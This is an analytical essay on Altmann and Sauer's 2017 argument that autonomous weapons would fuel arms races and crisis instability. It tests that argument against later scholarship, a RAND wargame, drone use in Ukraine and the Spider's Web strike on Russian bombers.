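# Altmann and Sauer on Autonomous Weapons, Arms Races and Crisis Instability

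## The article, its terms and its argument about arms races

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2013. Much of the debate has been about law and ethics, including whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether anyone may let it decide to kill. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, published in the journal *Survival*, focused instead on how the weapons would affect relations between armed rivals. They argued that AWS would spread easily, set off an arms race and make crises more dangerous, and that states should ban them before anyone fielded them.

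Jürgen Altmann taught experimental physics at the Technical University of Dortmund and specialised in assessing new military technologies. Frank Sauer taught international relations at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and had written a book on the non-use of US nuclear weapons. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, so they already favoured limits on autonomous weapons when they wrote the article.

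The article built on a blog post, as Sauer (2017) noted on the committee's website. The post, *Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer, 2016), appeared on 8 April 2016, three days before a third round of expert talks opened in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for discussing AWS. Altmann and Sauer wrote that delegates would discuss, for the third year running, where autonomy begins, whether the systems can obey the laws of war and who is accountable when they fail. Peace and stability had received much less attention. They wanted to bring back the concept of strategic stability, in which rivals feel little pressure to build up arms against each other or to strike first.

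### Automatic, autonomous and the grey area

Altmann and Sauer took their definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Read literally, it covers some weapons from the 1980s, such as the Patriot air-defence missile and the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun used against incoming missiles. Both can fire at a threat faster than any person could. Altmann and Sauer class such weapons as automatic because they are stationary or mounted on a ship or trailer, shoot at inanimate targets such as missiles and mortar shells, and repeat pre-programmed actions in a fairly controlled setting. An AWS, as they use the term, would operate for long periods in open and changing surroundings, attack inhabited vehicles, buildings or individual people, and might learn while operating.

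So the distinction depends at least as much on the setting, the duration and the target as on the machinery. Altmann and Sauer admit that this produces hard cases, and give the example of a defensive system that automatically fires back at the source of incoming fire. No person has picked that target, and the weapon is no longer purely defensive. Altmann and Sauer still kept the distinction as "a helpful mental exercise".

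Horowitz and Kahn (2026), both former Pentagon officials or advisers, think autonomous weapons should not be defined by a yes-or-no test. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they define autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both its technology and how people use it. They trace the idea to a light-chasing "electric dog" of 1916, whose inventor promised self-guiding boats and torpedoes. They also distinguish weapons from decision-support software, which recommends targets but leaves the decision to a commander.

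Altmann and Sauer themselves wrote that autonomy develops "over a continuum", so the disagreement is less about the facts than about whether to draw a line on that continuum. Diplomats in the UN expert group have the same trouble. The group adopted the report of its 2024 to 2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Horowitz and Kahn point out that it has agreed how to characterise the weapons but has not yet defined them.

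### Arms-race stability and crisis stability

The article distinguishes arms-race stability from crisis stability, using definitions that the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, wrote in 1985 for a study of missile defence. Arms-race stability is the absence of a cycle in which one side's deployment prompts a larger deployment by the other. The Office calls a deployment destabilising if the response to it is likely to induce "a still higher level of deployment on the first side". Crisis stability is the absence of strong incentives to attack quickly in a crisis. A weapon reduces it by giving leaders reasons to strike "before there is much time to collect reliable information". The Office had nuclear forces in mind, but Altmann and Sauer also apply the idea to conventional forces, and they include both the outbreak of war and escalation once war has begun.

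Missiles with several independently aimed warheads show how a single weapon can harm both arms race stability and crisis stability. Suppose two states have 100 land-based missiles each. With one warhead per missile, an attacker must use at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroys, so it gains nothing by going first. With ten warheads per missile, ten missiles can target all 100 of the enemy's, leaving 90 in reserve. Each side can then hope to disarm the other, and must fear being disarmed itself. During the Cold War, that fear increased the pressure to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads landed. An arms race produced these missiles, which made crises worse, and fear of a first strike in turn gave states a reason to build new weapons such as nuclear submarines.

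Altmann and Sauer write of "unwanted escalation" and "accidental war" without separating accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction that sends a drone into an enemy barracks. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that was not meant to escalate the conflict, such as a general ordering a strike on a radar without knowing that the enemy also relies on it to warn of nuclear attack. The difference matters for remedies because better testing might prevent the malfunction but would not prevent the strike.

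### Why they expected a race

Altmann and Sauer's argument begins with speed. A remotely piloted drone can't react until video has travelled over a radio link to its operator, the operator has decided what to do, and the command has travelled back. A drone that operates without this link avoids the delay, which gives it an advantage over a drone that reacts more slowly. It is also harder to jam or hijack, but Altmann and Sauer treat this as a much smaller benefit.

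To show where this leads, Altmann and Sauer cite Robert Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense in 2016. Work said that the United States would not let a machine make lethal decisions, and would delegate authority only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he worried about a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", which would force the United States to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer say he believes that the delegation of lethal authority will inexorably happen, but the words they quote are more tentative, and he added that the Pentagon had not fully worked the matter out.

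Altmann and Sauer then turn to cost. Much of the research behind AWS takes place in universities and companies with civilian customers. They cite lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Once a drone has sensors, a weapon and a computer, making it autonomous mostly requires software, which a rival can copy or steal by hacking. In 2017 they already thought it feasible to convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire whenever a simple algorithm recognised a pattern.

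Altmann and Sauer argue that AWS therefore offer few choke points. A nuclear programme needs ores and centrifuges, which export-control officials can watch for. A middling state, or perhaps an armed group, would face no comparable obstacle to acquiring a crude autonomous weapon. If a leading power deployed AWS, others would find it easy to follow and would therefore very likely do so. In the blog post, they had asked who would allow a "killer robot gap".

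Altmann and Sauer used ordinary armed drones as evidence. The number of states that had them rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. They also cited the Perdix test of October 2016, in which the US Department of Defense flew a swarm of 103 micro drones. A swarm is a group of many small aircraft that coordinate and act as one force. Two fighter jets had released such a swarm at Mach 0.6. The Pentagon advertised collective decision-making, formation flying and "self-healing". These abilities concern coordination rather than target selection, so Perdix did not meet the article's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

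The argument has a gap between proliferation and an arms race. Forty states could each buy a few autonomous drones and stop there, which would be worrying but would not be the cycle described by the Office of Technology Assessment, in which every response provokes a bigger one. Only the premise about speed can connect the two, since being fast is worth little once the enemy is just as fast. Altmann and Sauer seem unsure how strong this connection is. They write in the introduction that AWS are "bound to foment an arms race", but by the end of the relevant section they write that the weapons "could well trigger" one.

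### A two-state illustration

This example shows how a state that dislikes AWS might still build them. The numbers are invented and do not come from Altmann and Sauer. Two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and delegating target selection to machines. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

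If B holds back, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. Delegating gets A more whatever B does, so game theorists call it a dominant choice. The same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

If the weapons are unreliable, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that reduces the payoff by 20, the lone delegator's expected payoff falls from 4 to 2. Against a restrained rival, A now does better by restraining, 3 to 2, so mutual restraint is stable. But mutual delegation is also stable, because against a delegating rival A still prefers 2 to 1. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, restraint has an expected payoff of 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, while delegation yields 2 in either case.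 A does better by restraining only if p is greater than one half.

The effect of accidents also depends on which payoff they reduce. Altmann and Sauer mention friendly fire at machine speed, and note that it gives militaries a reason to keep people in the chain of decision. This danger threatens even a state that deploys alone, so it lowers the 4. The danger they stress most is a runaway interaction between two sides' machines, which lowers the 2s because it can occur only when both sides have the weapons. If the 2s fall to 0 and the 4 stays the same, each state does best by doing the opposite of the other. A should delegate if B will not, and hold back if B will. Fear of interaction alone is therefore a poor basis for mutual restraint, since each state would still like to be the only one with the weapons.

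### How hard are the weapons to copy?

A year before the article appeared, Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, disputed the assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They argued that designing and manufacturing an advanced weapon takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using it takes a supporting organisation and infrastructure. They tested both claims on loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target), surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. They concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were significantly exaggerated.

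Altmann and Sauer do not discuss this work, but their article contains part of an answer. They agree that a sophisticated AWS will be hard to build. They worry about crude ones from states or groups that care little about reliability or the laws of war.

The sceptics' forecast of how many states would have armed drones has held up poorly. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counts states with large, reusable, long-endurance armed drones, excluding one-way attack drones. It found 26 such states in its *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), four of them with drones that might not have been operational, and 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). It expected Kuwait, Angola, Croatia and Belgium to join them by the end of 2026. The article's figure of ten was produced by a different method, so the three numbers are not directly comparable, but the number of states with armed drones has clearly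 risen.

The way the drones spread complicates both sides' arguments. Of the 48 states, 23 got their first armed drones from Turkey. In early 2016, Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* attributed the growth largely to Chinese technology that was cheaper and easier to obtain than American technology. Gilli and Gilli may be right that few countries can build such aircraft, but this did little to limit their spread because other countries bought them. Since the market has a few big sellers, restricting their sales could still limit the spread, but states have not agreed to do this. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), no dedicated, binding instrument covers armed drones, and existing export-control arrangements cover the field only in part.

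The sceptics have a stronger case on whether states can use drones effectively than on whether they can acquire them. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), who cite Altmann and Sauer among those expecting drones to affect international stability, studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that large drones were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and needed expensive support and skilled crews. This is strong evidence about remotely piloted aircraft, but its implications for autonomous ones are mixed, because losing drones to radio jamming gives states a strong reason to build drones that need no radio link.

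### Is "arms race" the right term?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, objects to applying the term "arms race" to AI. He sees AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scholars usually reserve the term for abnormal growth in military spending. One definition, from Michael Wallace in 1979, sets normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year and an arms race at more than 10 per cent. American military spending on AI research was roughly $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

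The objection works against Wallace's definition but mostly fails against the article's, which comes from the Office of Technology Assessment. That definition depends on whether deployments provoke larger deployments and sets no threshold for spending. The sum is also six years old and covers AI research in general. Scharre's alternative to the arms race is close to what Altmann and Sauer feared. He describes a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, and he accepts that states might enter an "arms race in speed" that pushes people out of decisions and leaves everyone worse off.

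He adds that states may skimp on testing if they believe they are racing, a danger the article leaves out. His example is the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a particular aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. In the illustration above, a state that skips its tests believes it is choosing a 4 when the true figure is 2.

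### What has happened since

Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that AWS were not yet operational. Most drones that use AI in Ukraine still fall outside their definition because the machine engages the target but does not select it. In what pilots call "last mile" guidance, a person picks the target by remote control and machine vision locks on for the final approach.

A Ukrainian test in about mid-2024 went further. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public on 10 June. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, 2026).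 If the account is right, these drones clearly meet the article's definition, but it comes from the manufacturer. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that the killings were inferred from a couple of dead Russian soldiers seen afterwards through piloted drones. The test was a one-off, and a Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems.

There is more physical evidence for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Kramer (2026) described in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* for the *New York Times*. Operators had programmed a small drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Investigators found no antennas on the drones used in these attacks, but they did find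 a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted code that listed the kinds of object to attack. All this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from their photographs. However, Meduza (2026) noted that the published report does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

This drone strictly meets the definition, since no person chose what it would hit once it was in the air. But people had limited its targets to one class of object at the petrol station, whereas the quadcopters near Bakhmut could attack anything in an area. Horowitz and Kahn ask how autonomous a weapon is, which distinguishes the two cases better than a yes-or-no classification.

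The strike closely matches what Altmann and Sauer say about cost and choke points. The computer sells for a few hundred dollars, and resellers make it widely available in Russia even though Nvidia does not sell it there. Their argument about speed fits less well, because a propane tank does not manoeuvre and a drone gains nothing by attacking it half a second sooner. The Russians gained a weapon with no radio signal to jam and no pilot to hunt, at a time when pilots had become prime targets. Altmann and Sauer ranked this benefit second, but it seems to be the one that mattered in this strike.

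Ukraine has meanwhile been testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Russia and Ukraine both face jamming and have arrived at the same solution. The article predicts this, but the jamming alone could also explain it. No published evidence shows that either side's tests prompted the other's, and machine vision is still used at scale only in the last mile to the target.

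In the United States, drone swarms have moved from demonstrations like Perdix into army exercises such as Scarlet Dragon, at Fort Bragg in September 2026. The Maven Smart System, which US Central Command has used in Operation Epic Fury, is a decision-support system, not a weapon as either pair of authors uses the term. Officials' statements have changed more. Work promised restraint unless a rival's actions forced him to abandon it. Lawfare reported that Pete Hegseth, as defence secretary, ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Congress is more cautious, and the Senate's draft defence bill for the coming year contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI.

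## How a crisis could escalate, up to nuclear forces

Speed is as important to Altmann and Sauer's argument about crises as it is to their argument about arms races. They argue that AWS could turn a crisis into a war by accident, if software reacts to something that is not an attack, or on purpose, if a government sees an advantage in striking first. They also argue that the weapons would put nuclear forces at risk.

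### A clash that nobody ordered

In the accidental case, two states are in a severe crisis, and each thinks war could break out. Both have moved swarms close to each other. At that range an attack would be over before a person could react, so software has to dodge or shoot at the first signs of one, or risk losing the swarm. Then one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket, and its swarm fires. The other swarm detects a real attack and fires back. By the time an officer looks at a screen, both sides have losses and records of the other side attacking. Their governments, which already expected war, must decide whether it has begun.

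A sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could have the same effect as the glint. Altmann and Sauer add that nobody could test such encounters in advance. A state can test its swarm against its best guess at the enemy's software, but the enemy keeps the actual software secret and can change it at any time.

The argument needs four premises:

- Both sides have AWS and keep them within reach of each other.
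- The software may fire on signs of an attack, before anything has been hit.
- No person checks the decision in time.
- The clash spreads beyond the swarms.

Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation would not occur against an adversary without AWS. A government could also choose not to let its swarm fire early and program it to take the first hit, since losing a hundred cheap drones would be far less serious than losing a nuclear arsenal. That choice is harder if the swarm is protecting an aircraft carrier.

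A person may also be present without checking the system's output. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton imagine an AI system that warns of Russian tanks entering NATO territory and proposes several responses. A commander with only minutes to decide could not verify the warning and would probably rely on the system.

### How rare errors add up

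Even very reliable software would make mistakes if enough drones ran it for long enough. As an illustration, take two swarms of 103 drones each, the size of the Perdix swarm, and suppose that each drone raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours of operation. Together the 206 drones operate for 4,944 hours a day, so the expected number of false alarms is about 0.05 a day. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. Over thirty days the expected number is 1.48 and the chance rises to 77 per cent. (Small drones have little battery power, so each side would have to keep replacing them.)

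The errors would not be independent, though, because drones in a swarm would probably run copies of the same program and observe the same sky. In the extreme case, all 103 drones in a swarm make every mistake together. That leaves only two independent sources of error, and the chance of a false alarm in thirty days falls to about 1.4 per cent. But when a false alarm does occur, all the drones in the swarm raise it. A safeguard that let the swarm fire only if several drones detected an attack would therefore stop nearly all independent errors but none of the shared ones.

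Two rival swarms might share a weakness. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that neural networks in wide use are vulnerable to manipulated inputs, which can make them misidentify something with high confidence. Someone who wanted a war between two other states could try to exploit this.

A false alarm also need not lead to war. If one alarm in ten led to a shot, and one shot in ten led to a war, the chance of war would be about 1.5 per cent, not 77 per cent. That would still be worrying for a month-long standoff between major powers, but nobody knows the real rates.

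### Book prices, share prices and missile warnings

Altmann and Sauer support the scenario with cases in which programs or warning systems have already gone wrong. In April 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. This can happen without a malfunction. If one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 per cent more, each round raises both prices by about 24 per cent, and a $50 book passes $20 million after about 60 rounds.

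Two swarms could get into the same loop if each answered an attack with a slightly larger one. The loop would die out if one swarm reduced the attacks by more than the other increased them, for instance if one returned half of what it received and the other returned one and a half times what it received. The analogy is weaker for the consequences, because the price took weeks to rise, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. Unlike a price, an attack also has an upper limit because a swarm runs out of drones, so a clash between swarms can become a war only if other forces join in.

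The "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010 happened much faster. A large sale of futures contracts set off a cascade of automated trading, and the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 per cent. Altmann and Sauer stress the role of circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too quickly. Brown, Gould and Hamilton have less confidence in them, noting that the crash exposed the limits of breakers that covered whole indices and led to new ones for individual shares. They also say that human investors made the crash worse by selling as prices fell, which suggests that adding people to a fast-moving system does not always slow it down.

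The bigger difference is that an exchange can stop all its traders at once, but no authority can stop two armies that way. Altmann and Sauer make this point, and it strengthens their case, because if programs can get out of control in a regulated market, they can do so more easily in a war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that treaties could require a shared circuit breaker in military AI, which would pause attacks if, for example, the number of combatants or fronts grew too fast. They concede that an aggressor might get what it wanted while staying below the limit.

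The stakes in Cold War false alarms came closest to those of a real war. Both superpowers received mistaken warnings of nuclear attack, from causes such as sunlight on clouds and a training tape that someone had fed into the warning system. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), a siren went off in a Soviet bunker just after midnight on 26 September 1983, and the word "Launch" appeared on the duty officer's screen. In all these cases people double-checked and held back. They had time to do so because bombers would have taken hours to arrive and missiles 10 to 30 minutes. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Moscow and Washington also had a hotline.

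These cases are good evidence that warning systems fail repeatedly and that time helps people catch the failures. They are weaker evidence about swarms. The officers had every reason to doubt a warning when acting on it could have led to nuclear war. There would be less reason to build hesitation into a program protecting some drones, but a mistake by that program would also do far less damage.

### RAND's wargame

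The American research institute RAND played out a crisis of this kind in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China, by then the dominant power in East Asia, faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with AI and autonomous systems. The lead author, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. China left many decisions to AI but still had crewed ships and submarines. The Americans and Japanese mostly kept people in charge and put machines in the line of fire.

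The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020), a Japanese organisation, recounts the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI command system, but this had little effect. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy, while China watched. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

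China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. Wong said these deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew with damage and casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering an attack on Chinese carriers.

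RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The Americans were baffled by a move that an AI had recommended, and attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft may have seemed low-risk because nobody would die. The side that mostly kept people in charge was the first to kill anyone, and there was no false alarm or split-second battle between swarms.

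RAND's explanation is that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when the roles are reversed. On this view, replacing crews with machines can reduce the danger as long as people still control them. But players also changed the autonomy settings on their systems to show resolve. This is worrying for Altmann and Sauer's scenario because it gives governments a reason to remove human control during a crisis, when they most need it.

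RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games. No control group played the same scenario without autonomous weapons, so we cannot tell from the game how much those weapons contributed to the escalation. A blockade of Japan and attacks on its shipping might well lead to war between purely crewed forces too. Most wargames lack a control group, according to War on the Rocks. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games as a randomised trial, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, but these varied what players knew about a rival's AI and did not measure the effect of autonomous weapons.

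### Reasons to strike first

Altmann and Sauer also think AWS would encourage deliberate attacks, including surprise attacks, for three reasons. Uncrewed weapons spare the attacker's soldiers, which makes an attack less risky politically, especially in democracies. Small drones can be cheap and disposable. A swarm can overwhelm a defence by attacking from many directions at once. A small drone could carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, but that is enough to kill a leader or damage sensitive equipment, and larger aircraft could bring the drones close to their targets.

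Altmann and Sauer say that none of these factors is decisive alone, and that a weapon's low price does not necessarily make anyone more likely to use it. An example with invented numbers shows why the combination could matter. Suppose a government thinks its rival will attack with probability q. It would lose 100 if it were attacked, 50 if it attacked first, and nothing if there were peace. Waiting has an expected loss of 100q, so striking first gives a smaller loss only if q is above one half. If AWS reduce the loss from attacking first to 20, the threshold falls to one fifth. If swarms also raise the loss from being attacked to 200, it falls to one tenth. Each side knows that the other's threshold has fallen too, which gives it a reason to raise its own estimate of q.

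This temptation can arise when only one side has AWS, whereas the clash between swarms requires both sides to have them. A state with AWS may be even keener to attack a state without them. Altmann and Sauer's statement that their escalation mechanisms apply only between two states with AWS is therefore too broad.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from 2023, lends some support to the argument. It models a confrontation between major powers over a third country and finds that AWS could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic costs and increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. However, robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for intervention in a proposed scenario. This is only mild evidence against the claim about casualties, because Altmann and Sauer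 expected the effect mainly in democracies.

### The threat to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. If both sides have it, neither can gain by attacking first. Submarines and mobile missiles provide much of this capability because they are hard to find and to track for long enough to hit.

Altmann and Sauer argue that conventionally armed swarms could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Drones could attack missiles and bombers directly, or damage the antennas and sensors that the country needs to detect an attack and order a response. Autonomous underwater vehicles could follow nuclear-armed submarines and, even if unarmed, report their positions to forces that could attack them. Experts disagree about whether such tracking is feasible.

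Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence in a disarming strike with swarms, but think the mere possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous. Geist and Lohn (2018), in RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, likewise write that AI's perceived potential affects deterrence, whether or not the capabilities exist. A state cannot easily prove that its drones cannot find a rival's submarines, and the rival has good reason to assume the worst.

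Horowitz and colleagues write that the more a state doubts its ability to retaliate, the more attractive it may find risky automation in its nuclear forces, including automated launch procedures. A state that falls behind in conventional weapons may also rely more on nuclear ones. Both reactions would make a false alarm more dangerous and could let the clash between swarms escalate to nuclear war.

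### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces with small drones. In Operation Spider's Web, its security service hid the drones in wooden cabins on lorries, had unwitting Russian drivers park the lorries near air bases, and opened the cabin roofs by remote control. It launched 117 drones, which cost $600 to $1,000 each according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Together they cost at most about $117,000, not counting the lorries and 18 months of preparation.

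Pilots in Ukraine flew these drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, with autopilot software to keep them steady when the signal lagged. Ukrainian planners had chosen in advance which aircraft to hit and which points on them to aim for, so the drones were not AWS. Janes reported a claim by Ukraine's security service that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. But CEPA, another think tank, found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach. The attack is evidence of what cheap drones can do to nuclear forces, but not of how autonomous ones would behave.

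Ukraine initially claimed to have attacked 41 targets. Russia denied losing any aircraft, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia faces struggle to replace bombers lost in Ukrainian drone strikes* (2025). Liang made the most careful count in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025), using foreign officials' statements and analyses of images. He concluded that the drones had most likely destroyed seven Tu-95MS strategic bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane.

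Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Moscow would have to respond, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons or change its position in peace talks. Its air raids on Ukraine grew heavier, from about 90 aerial weapons a day in January 2025 to 140 a day in August, according to The Insider. Since the comparison starts five months before the attack, it does not show how much of the increase, if any, was retaliation.

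There are good reasons why the attack did not escalate further. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that bombers account for only about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. The rest are on missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines, so Russia could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy allows nuclear use if an attack on critical infrastructure would disrupt its nuclear response, or if Russia detects a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. Losing a few bombers hardly disrupted Russia's ability to respond, and the drones took off inside Russia rather than flying in across the border.

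Russia had also been regularly using the bombers to launch conventional missiles. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, argues that this made them legitimate targets and that attacking them no longer risked nuclear retaliation. A German military official said Russia was preparing some of them for strikes on Ukraine when the drones hit them, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian attack damaged 10% of Russia's strategic bombers, Germany says* (2025).

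The attack supports Altmann and Sauer's claim that small, cheap drones can destroy nuclear delivery systems, but it also suggests that such destruction doesn't automatically lead to nuclear war. It made other countries nervous, as Altmann and Sauer had predicted. The next day, the chief of staff of the US Air Force wondered aloud how the United States would cope with a similar attack. Starchak thinks that further operations could target missile systems and docked submarines, whose locations are also known.

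Altmann and Sauer's main fear remains untested because it concerns two nuclear-armed rivals, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Russia therefore had no reason to think the drones were clearing the way for a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Ukraine also claimed responsibility at once. Starchak asks how a state could identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. In a crisis between Russia and the United States, drones emerging from an unidentified lorry beside a missile base or command post could look like the start of a disarming strike, and the targeted country's leaders might have only minutes to decide whether it was.

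## The case that autonomous weapons need not destabilise

Most scholars who doubt that AWS must destabilise relations between rivals accept that the weapons could. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told a seminar that conventional military autonomy might pose a "large risk" to crisis stability, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. He and other doubters dispute the narrower claim that AWS will be destabilising whatever armies and governments choose to do with them.

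### Speed and control

In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", Horowitz looked separately at two properties of autonomous weapons. They may act faster than weapons with human operators, and they may leave people with less control over what happens on the battlefield. According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he used security studies and military history to ask how each property affects arms races, deterrence, crises and wartime escalation.

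Speed and loss of control don't always go together. A ship's gun fires very fast at a narrow set of targets, while an underwater drone on a month's patrol is slow but may be impossible to recall. In an arms race, speed gives a military a reason to buy the weapons, while loss of control gives it a reason to hesitate. In a crisis, loss of control adds the risk of accidents, and speed can also do harm. Horowitz told the seminar that a country fighting at machine speed might win sooner but might also lose sooner. A government that fears losing within hours may order its nuclear forces to launch on warning, or let commanders launch without asking.

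How these effects balance depends partly on how much people trust the machines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three periods in the life of a technology. At first people trust it too much, as when Patriot missile crews in 2003 relied on faulty identification of friend and foe and shot at their own side. Then they trust it too little, as when Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones existed. With experience, their trust comes to match the technology's performance. On this view, pessimists and optimists about military AI may both be right at different times.

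Horowitz thinks the early period is the most dangerous, and the model doesn't predict how long it lasts. It could last a long time for AWS. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, points out that what militaries learn from an encounter between two older systems may not apply to the next generation. If rivals keep replacing their software to stay ahead, they may never get enough experience with one version to know how far to trust it.

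### Can a state still retaliate?

Horowitz expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, since they gain little from a fast but unreliable system. He suggests that automation would tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which see their arsenals as vulnerable, more than it tempts the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers is consistent with this, since Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

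He also doubts that AI will soon make arsenals vulnerable. To disarm a country, an attacker must track all its mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they move. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres half an hour later. The attacker also has to succeed nearly every time, because a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, it will destroy all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20).

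A drone following a submarine must be quiet and run for weeks on a small battery, and it can hardly communicate under water. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take a huge number of sensors.

These odds could change quickly, however. If the chance of destroying each launcher rose from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 20 would rise from 12 to 82 per cent. Horowitz accepts that the risk grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. To show how widely experts disagree about the pace, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected software to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 to almost 85. Within nine years of the survey, AI systems were proving long-open conjectures. Submarines look safer than launchers on land, because better software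 does not increase an underwater drone's battery capacity.

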